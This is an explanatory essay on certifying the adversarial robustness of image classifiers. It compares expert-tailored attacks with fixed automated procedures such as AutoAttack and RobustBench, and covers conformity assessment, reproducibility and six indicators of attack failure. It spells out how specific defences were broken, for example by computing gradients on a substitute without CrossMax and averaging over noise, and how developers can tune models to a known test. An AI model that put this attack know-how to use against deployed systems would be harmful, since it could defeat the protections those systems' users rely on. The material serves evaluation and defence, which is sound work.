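# Expert-Tailored Attacks and Repeatable Automated Attacks in the Certification of AI Robustness

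## Attacks as tests, and what certification asks of a test

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by searching for altered inputs that fool the model and counting how often they succeed. Certification, the formal confirmation by an independent body that a product meets stated requirements, needs the same kind of measurement, but the body also has to treat every applicant alike, and another laboratory should be able to confirm the result. This is hard because the attacks that break the most defences are those an expert designs for one defence at a time.

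In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an image classifier that takes in several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its inner layers. They tested it with AutoAttack, a published suite of attacks that runs with the same settings on every model, and it did well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from the original code and ran AutoAttack again. The model correctly classified 61.8% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both figures agreed with those Fort and Lakshminarayanan had published for that code. An attack that the team designed specifically for this classifier reduced its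 accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels slightly so as to increase the model's error the most. The team found that CrossMax, the defence's rule for combining the layers' scores, made the gradient unreliable, and that the random noise made it even less reliable. They therefore computed their attack on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table gives the percentage of 100 test images from each set that the model still classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

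| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging the gradient over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also more steps, more averaging, another error measure | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result per image from this and another tailored attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

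The attack used only published techniques, and the work was in finding out which ones were needed against this defence. Such episodes are common. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than a decade in which tailored attacks broke new defences.

### The terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks fail. Some defences filter the input or add randomness. Adversarial training, one of the few that have held up, trains the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly.

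Nobody can defend against an attacker without limits, who could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make to the input, and what the attacker knows and has access to. In the case above, the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, and any wrong class counted as success. The attacker also had white-box access, and so could see the model's weights and internals. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers to queries.

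These labels are loose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) prefers to list what the attacker may know: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and what kind of answer a query returns. It also rejects artificial caps on the attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is not more robust for that reason than one that takes one second. On this view, a test laboratory's budget limits how much it can test but does not narrow the robustness claim being tested.

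The permitted changes can be contentious too. The 8/255 limit is meant to allow only changes that would not alter what a person sees, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, disputed that it always does so. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same classes as the model, labelling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found other successful changes with no such visible meaning. Still, whoever writes the threat model into a requirement has to decide what counts as a fair attack before the test begins.

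### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes that the threat model permits. For $n$ test inputs, robust accuracy is

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts only if the model is right under every permitted change. No tester can try them all: a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 settings for each. The tester instead runs an attack $A$, which proposes one altered input $A(x_i)$ for each test input, and measures

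$$R_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Since $A(x_i)$ is only one of the permitted inputs, its term cannot be smaller than the minimum over all of them. Hence $R(f)\le R_A(f)$, so every attack gives an upper bound on $R(f)$. AutoAttack's 61.8% was correct as an upper bound, but as an estimate it would be about 50 points too high. Sampling error is far too small to explain that gap, since with 100 images it is only about ten points either way.

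In practice, both quantities are called "robust accuracy". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the term for a model's accuracy under one fixed-step gradient attack, and warns that such figures are sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. A figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack and its settings. Several attacks give a tighter bound than one, and Athalye and colleagues advised testers to take the best attack for each image separately. On CIFAR-10, the two tailored attacks left accuracies of 11.3% and 13.8% individually, and 10.9% when combined this way, as the last row of the table shows.

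Attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, needs similar care, and a requirement that sets a maximum rate has to state which inputs it counts. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhang and colleagues credited AutoAttack with a success rate of 52% on CIFAR-100, which is 100 minus 47.9 and so includes images that the model already got wrong. (They attacked those images too because a randomised model sometimes gets them right.) Under Jung and Szyller's definition, the same result is about 25%.

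A successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can test the altered input, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. The gradient may be misleading, as it was with CrossMax, or the attack may have the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives the classifier a dummy output for every class, trains it to assign attacked images to the dummy for their true class, and then counts that dummy as the true class. AutoAttack looks for a change that lowers the true class's score below any other score. The dummy's score is the easiest to raise, so the attack tends to end with the dummy scoring highest, which the defence still counts as correct. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 58.61% robust accuracy after 4,900 steps. An attack that lowered the scores of the true class and its dummy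 together left 32.01% after 100 steps and 29.52% after 1,000. More computing would not have helped AutoAttack here, because its objective was wrong for this defence.

A mathematical proof can set a lower bound on robustness. Machine-learning researchers use the term "certified robustness" when a method guarantees, in some cases only with high probability, that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's output. The term does not refer to a certificate from a certification body. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a guarantee of certified robustness, whereas a claim of, for example, 60% robust accuracy already allows for failures. To refute the 60% claim, an attacker has to make the model fail on more than 40% of the test set.

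### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive when the attacker builds it after the defender has fully specified the defence, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. An attack is therefore adaptive only in relation to a particular defence.

The term "adaptive attack" has caused confusion. A paper accepted by a leading security conference in 2024 stated that its defence, Sabre, resisted adaptive attacks. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reports that Sabre's authors meant only that AutoAttack succeeded no more often than a simpler attack. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, which had been replacing a useful gradient with a worse one, and the defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The authors revised Sabre three times, and breaking each version took a different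 small change to the attack, such as commenting out a line or adding a minus sign.

Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker must start again after any such revision, with knowledge of the new defence. An adaptive result therefore applies only to the exact version of the system that was tested. A certifier who wants such a result has to fix the version before the attack starts and decide which later changes call for a new test.

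### Who demonstrates conformity, and to whom

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies assessments by who performs them. In first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs first-party assessment, as does a security firm, however skilled, that a developer hires and directs to attack its model.

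A test laboratory tests a product and reports the data. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, stress that the laboratory's report is evidence and contains no statement that the product conforms. A certification body reviews the evidence, decides whether the product conforms, and if so issues a statement of conformity, called a certificate. If the product's provider issues the statement instead, it is called a declaration. An accreditation body in turn confirms that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

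Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard for water pipes that states the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test it. The laboratory raises the pressure and checks whether the pipe holds. A threat model is like the stated pressure, but no instrument applies every permitted change at once, so someone has to search for a change that makes the AI system fail.

Expert-tailored attacks do not fit neatly into the official definitions. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic "according to a procedure", while inspection may rest on professional judgement. An expert who invents an attack while studying a defence seems closer to an inspector. But a procedure is only a specified way to carry out an activity, and the definition does not set how detailed the specification must be, so a certification scheme could perhaps specify how the expert works without specifying the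 attack.

### What a laboratory can repeat

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and measurements are repeated over a short time. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets the same result again, and reproducible if a different laboratory gets it too. ISO (1994), in its standard 5725-1 on measurement methods, lists the operator among the sources of variation and notes that results usually vary more between operators than for one operator over a short time. This variation is likely to be large in a tailored attack, because the operator supplies most of the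 method.

Suppose two applicants submit equally weak models, but only one is tested by a laboratory with a gifted attacker. That applicant fails and the other gets the certificate. An applicant who appeals a failure needs a result that a second laboratory can check. The same problem arises in trade between countries. Carnahan and Phelps explain that World Trade Organization rules encourage members to accept each other's assessment results when they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A government will find that hard to judge if the outcome depends on who ran the test.

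How well an attack-based test can meet these demands depends on whether the laboratory repeats a procedure, the search for an attack, or an attack already found.

Repeating a procedure means running the same steps with the same settings. AutoAttack did well by this standard in the opening case, where two separate groups ran it on the same defence and their figures agreed. Both figures were about 50 points too high, so their agreement did not show that the test measured robustness.

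A successful search starts from a description of the defence and its code and ends in a working attack. Another expert who starts afresh may find a different attack, or none. The opening case offers a little evidence of agreement. Two groups attacked the defence concurrently before combining their reports, and their final attacks both worked around CrossMax in the same way, leaving accuracies of 11.3% and 13.8% on CIFAR-10. But this reveals little about what two ordinary laboratories would find, because the groups included AutoAttack's creators and several of the best-known breakers of defences, and the published figures come from the joint report. An outsider usually can't retrace a search either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, complained that papers typically show only the final, successful attack, not how its designers found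 it or what else they tried.

Replaying an attack requires no such insight. A laboratory takes the stored inputs, checks that each stays within the permitted changes, and runs them through the model. Zhang and colleagues learned the value of replay from their first version, which reported accuracy near zero. Fort could not reproduce that result with his own code. He found that their code ran for up to 20 rounds and, in each one, measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After three rounds the change had reached about 23.6/255, and it could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error. Their corrected attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence and data. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 14%, above the first claim but still far below the 47.9% measured with AutoAttack.

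Randomised defences also need a rule for when an attack counts as successful, because the same image can fool the model on one run and not on the next. For some of these defences, Athalye and colleagues also reported a strict count, in which an attack succeeded only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

Under such a rule, a laboratory can defend a failing verdict just by replaying stored failures. If the pass mark is 50% robust accuracy on 100 images, 51 stored failures are enough to fail the model, no matter who found them or how long it took. A passing verdict can't be defended this way because it rests on a search that found too few failures, so it is only as reliable as that search was thorough.

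## Running a fixed automated attack procedure

Evaluators can control the search for attacks by fixing the attacks and their settings in advance and using them on every model. For language models, they can do this with fixed sets of prompts. For image classifiers, the usual choice is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Croce and Hein built it because researchers kept overestimating how robust their own defences were, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. They attributed this to testers having to tune attacks for each new defence, so they designed a procedure that needs no tuning.

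### Choosing the step size automatically

AutoAttack builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular white-box attack. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and changes the image in small steps to increase it. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ steps, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. When the threat model limits the change in each colour value to $\varepsilon$, one step is

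$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Each colour value moves by $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $P$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image or left the valid colour range.

In standard PGD, the tester chooses a step size $\eta$ and keeps it constant. Croce and Hein tried seven step sizes for 1,000 iterations each and found that the loss usually levelled off early. Very small steps avoided this but gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, and requiring "at least 1,000 iterations" would achieve little by itself.

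Their variant, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, which is enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other, and each update keeps some of the previous movement. At each checkpoint, the algorithm either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, but never shorter than 6% of the total. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore with large steps, and the later checkpoints let it refine what it has found.

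At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, which means 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps. It also halves the step size if the size did not change at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss has not risen since. After halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. APGD leaves the tester to choose only the number of iterations, and AutoAttack fixes that number too.

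Across 43 models, APGD with the usual loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, slightly below the 54.84% left by the best single PGD setting. But the best PGD setting varied from model to model, and APGD removes the need to guess it.

### A loss that survives rescaling

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For correct class $y$, cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

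$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient is nearly zero. A computer with limited precision may round it to exactly zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

A model's gradient can vanish without the model becoming any more robust. Suppose a model assigns three classes logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.98, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying the model's logits by 100 doesn't change its answer to any image, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein observed this effect in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below the 81.30% on unaltered images. Dividing the logits by a constant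 was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective.

Their solution is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-c}{h-t}$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $h$ and $t$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is negative when $c$ is greater than $r$ and positive when $r$ is greater than $c$. In the example the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2)=-0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-400/800$, which is still $-0.5$ because the factor cancels. Any constant added to all the logits also cancels. On the Atzmon model, a version of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

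The formula also requires a third-highest logit, and the version aimed at a chosen class requires a fourth, so neither works for a model with only two possible answers. A laboratory has to change the procedure before testing such a model.

### Four attacks and the worst case for each image

AutoAttack combines the two versions of APGD with two existing attacks of a different kind.

| Attack | Method | Settings |
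|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any wrong answer | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Follows the gradient towards a chosen wrong class | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the model's scores | One run of 5,000 queries |

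The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 they include every wrong class, but on CIFAR-100 they leave out 90 of the 99. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

The procedure counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Suppose a tester has ten images. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, which leaves 60% robust accuracy, and attack B breaks images 3 to 7, which leaves 50%. Together they break images 1 to 7, so the combined robust accuracy is 30%. Reporting the average, 55%, would be a mistake, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Testers can save time by running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, without changing how broken images are counted.

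Combining the attacks matters mostly because each kind can fail badly on some model. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square Attack was up to 70 points worse, and FAB up to 59. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, always less than 12 points worse than the best attack.

Croce and Hein ran the whole AutoAttack procedure on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, it measured lower robustness than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Most later papers on image defences report an AutoAttack figure. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for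 a new defence and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

A fixed automated attack procedure suits a certification body well as a minimal test, because the operator needs no insight into the defence and every applicant faces the same attacks. Croce and Hein estimate that their procedure, AutoAttack, takes about as much computation as developers were already using, on average, to evaluate their own defences.

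### The fixed figure beside the best known one

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, shows how far a fixed procedure can be trusted in practice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set it up with AutoAttack as the standard test. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of accepting developers' figures, and mark an entry as unverified if they have not received the model. They list AutoAttack's result next to the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack reported to them has achieved.

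In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from a 2024 paper, had 73.71% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. The best known robust accuracy was lower than AutoAttack's figure for 16 of the 99 entries, and by more than one percentage point for only four. AutoAttack therefore seems to come close to the best that other attacks have achieved against conventional adversarially trained models.

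Agreement may also mean that nobody has tried very hard. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used software to assemble a fixed set of attacks. They improved on the best known figure for 29 of 45 leading models, yet none of the notes on the CIFAR-10 list credits their result.

The ranking can change where the columns differ. The table compares four entries that each add a component to an existing robust model against their base models. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, from the CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses part of the variation in a network's inner features, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

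| Addition and base model | Base, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | Base, best known | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.71 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 71.07 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.58 | 71.28 | 66.56 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-100 model | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.66 | 42.25 |

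In all four cases, the modified model scores higher than its base on AutoAttack but lower on the best known figure. Two of the reversals are well under a point, and the comparison is slightly uneven because the modified models have had attacks fitted to them that the base models may not have. But a certifier with a pass mark of 75% on AutoAttack would have accepted the first modified model and rejected its base, even though the known attacks give no reason to think the modified model is more robust.

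The attacks that produced the lower figures were simple for tailored attacks. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran APGD but replaced the new operator with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For the neural ODE model, they used the base model to compute altered images and tried them on the modified one.

### Systems that the procedure does not fit

Croce and colleagues did not expect AutoAttack to work on every model, so they restricted which ones could enter. A model must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. They argued that defences which break these rules usually hinder the attack without adding much robustness.

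If a model rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An expert can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but which approximation works depends on the defence, and Croce and colleagues concluded that such attacks "can hardly be standardized". Test-time defences use optimisation to adjust the input or the model before each answer. The attacker would have to compute the gradient through the whole optimisation loop, which takes a great deal of computation or is impossible, so attackers usually write a loss by hand for each case instead.

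Croce and Hein offered a modified procedure for randomised models. It averages the gradient over 20 computations at each step and reports the mean over five runs. It also drops FAB, because FAB's altered images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise makes them fail. They ran the procedure on six randomised models, testing three of them at two different limits on how much an image could be changed. It gave lower figures than the developers had in all nine tests, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%. Croce and colleagues cautioned that averaging the gradient is often effective but not always enough.

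Systems that pair the classifier with a detector, a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, are another awkward case. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* reports that even simple detectors caught nearly all the images AutoAttack produced at the 8/255 limit, and concludes that the attack is unrealistically strong, since such images would rarely succeed in practice. That conclusion holds for an attacker who ignores the detector. AutoAttack's losses target only the classifier's errors and do not account for whether an image looks suspicious. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the loss and search for images that get past both. A good score for the combined system under AutoAttack would therefore be weak evidence of its robustness to such an attacker.

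Entry rules do not fully solve the problem. RobustBench accepted the MeanSparse models. Its automatic warning for unreliable results, which compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks, did not flag them. The classifier with dummy outputs that Yu and colleagues broke does not obviously violate any of the three rules either.

A leaderboard can also exclude a model that it cannot test reliably. This is harder for a certification body, because refusing to assess a randomised classifier would favour other designs for reasons that have more to do with the test than with safety. If the body accepts the application, it needs another way of testing the classifier.

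### Tuning to a known test

Developers know what a fixed procedure contains, and they can run it as often as they like before they apply for certification. Croce and colleagues worried that defences would become overadapted to AutoAttack.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true robust accuracy of 40%, and AutoAttack overestimates them by between 0 and 10 points. If the developer submits the version with the best score, which is also the one AutoAttack overestimates most, the certifier sees 50%. The effect would probably be stronger in certification than in research, because more money depends on the result.

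Fresh test images would not help much here, since the model has adapted to the attacks and not to the images. A laboratory could keep some of its attacks secret. The result need not be unaccountable, because an applicant who failed could still check it by replaying the stored images. But those images would also help the developer work out the attack, so secrecy would become less effective with every failure. RobustBench instead invites anyone to submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and its maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary on its software page. Open submission works for public research models, but a company may not want to give its model to every interested attacker.

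### When the same attack gives different results

A fixed procedure is meant to give two laboratories the same answer, which requires them to run the same code under the same conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested how much these details matter. It collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Each implementation ran with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments, and was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both the forward passes that produce an answer and the backward passes that produce a gradient.

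For each image they recorded the smallest successful change. From these they drew a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change, and they compared it with the curve from the best result that any attack had achieved on each image. If $A$ is the area under one attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the combined curve, $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ the size of change at which the combined attacks break every image, the attack's optimality is

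$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

A score of 100% means the attack matched the combined result at every size, and 0% means it broke nothing. Cinà and colleagues averaged the score over several models.

APGD, the core of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code when the threat model limited the sum of all the changes to an image. The version in the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26% because, by default, it started the attack from five random points instead of one. The extra starting points used up the budget before the search reached smaller changes, although they would normally make an attack stronger. The two versions might well have ranked differently with an unlimited budget, so the budget belongs in the specification along with the code.

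Using the original code does not always help either. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the original APGD scored 39.1% for optimality, which measures how well an attack finds small changes, when the threat model limited the change in each colour value. A version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. It used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. Given this difference, "the laboratory ran APGD" is too vague for a test report, although the 58-point gap in optimality does not mean that the two versions would report robust accuracies 58 points apart at a fixed limit.

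Some implementations had programming errors, such as crashing when the first step failed to fool the model on every image. Testers can see a crash, but a weak default setting is harder to notice because it produces a normal-looking figure that overstates the product's robustness.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) applied these findings to certification in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. A model that withstands a poorly implemented attack may be easy to fool with a better one, and they warned against using off-the-shelf implementations in regulatory settings without validating them. A certification scheme could fix the exact code version, loss, number of restarts and budget. It could also ask each laboratory to run its copy on a public model with a known result, much as laboratories check instruments against a reference sample. RobustBench's library, which has more than 80 robust models, would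 be a good source of these public models.

### Linking automated results to regulations

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents open-source software that treats the results of a standard procedure as evidence of compliance. The software screens a model for signs of misleading gradients, runs a selection from more than 50 attacks under several kinds of limits on changes to the input, and produces a report that links the results to seven regulatory frameworks. These include Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

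Testing under several kinds of limit is better than testing under one. Talluri examined ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench whose published figures used a limit on the change to each colour value. When he counted the worst result over all the kinds of limit, robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average. An applicant's model could pass under the limit it was trained for and still be weak against changes that a different kind of limit allows.

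The evidence for the screening step is weaker. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of configurations with misleading gradients, but he chose the threshold for its main signal to reach that rate on the same 12 known configurations. That signal is the average size of the gradient, and the screening flags a model when the value is large. A model whose gradient has vanished, like the one from Atzmon and colleagues, would score close to zero, so the software's other signals would have to catch it. The screening also flagged two of the ten leaderboard models, although RobustBench lists no attack that does better than AutoAttack at the accuracies given for them. The claim that screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack is also unclear, because Talluri says in one place that a full AutoAttack run takes about 360 seconds and in another that it takes 1,080 to 5,420 seconds, depending on the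 model. He acknowledges that he tested only on CIFAR-10 and that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models.

A more basic problem with using the software's summary score as a pass mark is that adding an ineffective attack can raise it. The score adds 40% of the accuracy on unaltered inputs, 40% of one minus the mean attack success rate, and 20% of the share of inputs with a mathematical guarantee. A model with 90% accuracy, no guarantees and one attack that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.52. Adding a second attack that always fails lowers the mean success rate to 30% and raises the score to 0.64, even though the model is as easy to break as before. A certification score should use the worst case, as AutoAttack does for each image, so that an extra attack can lower the score but never raise it.

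A table links parts of the procedure to regulations. For example, it matches attacks under several limits to NIST's "measure" function, and the screening step and worst-case report to Article 15. Producing the table took 0.3 seconds for each of three models of very different sizes. It is useful for planning and audits because it records which kinds of risk have been tested and can expose gaps, such as a requirement about poisoned training data for which the applicant has no test.

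It can't establish that the attacks were strong enough, and it doesn't supply a threat model or a pass mark where the regulation leaves them open. AutoAttack's misleading figure for Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the far lower one from the tailored attack would both fit under the same heading for Article 15. Talluri notes that Article 15 prescribes no evaluation protocol, and the first untested assumption he lists is that a fixed attack suite represents safety. The correspondences are his own reading of the seven texts, and a certification body would have to check them before relying on them.

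## Checking that an attack worked as intended

An assessor trying to tell a robust model from a failed attack can check the attack's records for signs that it malfunctioned, or plant a weakness in the model and see whether the attack finds it. Researchers published a systematic version of each check in 2022.

### How gradient attacks fail

Some models have no gradient that the attack can use. When a model is very confident, rounding can turn its gradient into zero, as it did in the CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same fault in two-class classifiers trained on voting data, where a modified version of the DLR loss overcame it. A component such as JPEG compression has no useful derivative, a problem called shattered gradients. In other models the gradient exists but changes so erratically from one point to the next that following it does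 not help the attack.

A second cause of failure is a loss that does not track whether the attack succeeds. AutoAttack had this problem with the dummy outputs that Yu and colleagues studied. Attacks that ignore a detector fail similarly. A third cause is stopping too early, because the attack takes too few steps or steps that are too small.

Finally, the code may return the wrong image, because an attack can reach an image that fools the model and then move on to one that does not. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack has a related flaw. It returns the original image if it finds none that fools the model it is run on. This does no harm when that model is the defence itself, but when it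 is a substitute, a discarded image might have fooled the defended model.

Running an attack at several limits on how much the input may change can reveal a failure without special software. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise as the limit grows. On one of the voting classifiers, the robust accuracy measured with APGD both rose and fell as the limit grew, which suggests that the attack was failing at some of the limits.

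### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned these causes into six measurements, each with a prescribed fix.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Ignore the faulty component's derivative, as if it passed its input through unchanged |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more on average very close to the image | Average the loss over many random changes |
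| 3. Silent success | The last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps bring 1% or more of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| 5. Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real defence | Use a loss and a substitute that cover every part of the defence |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

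The second and fourth indicators need a formula. For the second, the tester computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001:

$$V=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The indicator triggers if $V\ge 0.1$. For the fourth, the attack tries to lower a loss that measures the distance from a wrong answer. If $B_k$ is the lowest loss up to step $k$ and the attack takes $n$ steps,

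$$D=\frac{B_{n-10}-B_n}{B_0-B_n}$$

Suppose the loss starts at 5, reaches 1.2 after 40 steps and ends at 1 after 50. Then $D=(1.2-1)/(5-1)=0.05$, or 5%. This exceeds the 1% threshold, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

The 10% threshold for $V$ leaves a wide margin. On the nine models in the main experiments, the average $V$ was at least 0.41 for the two with erratic gradients and at most about 0.03 for the others. Pintor and colleagues chose cautious thresholds because they considered a missed failure worse than a false alarm. However, they set the thresholds using the same models they used to demonstrate the method, so a standard would need evidence from other models.

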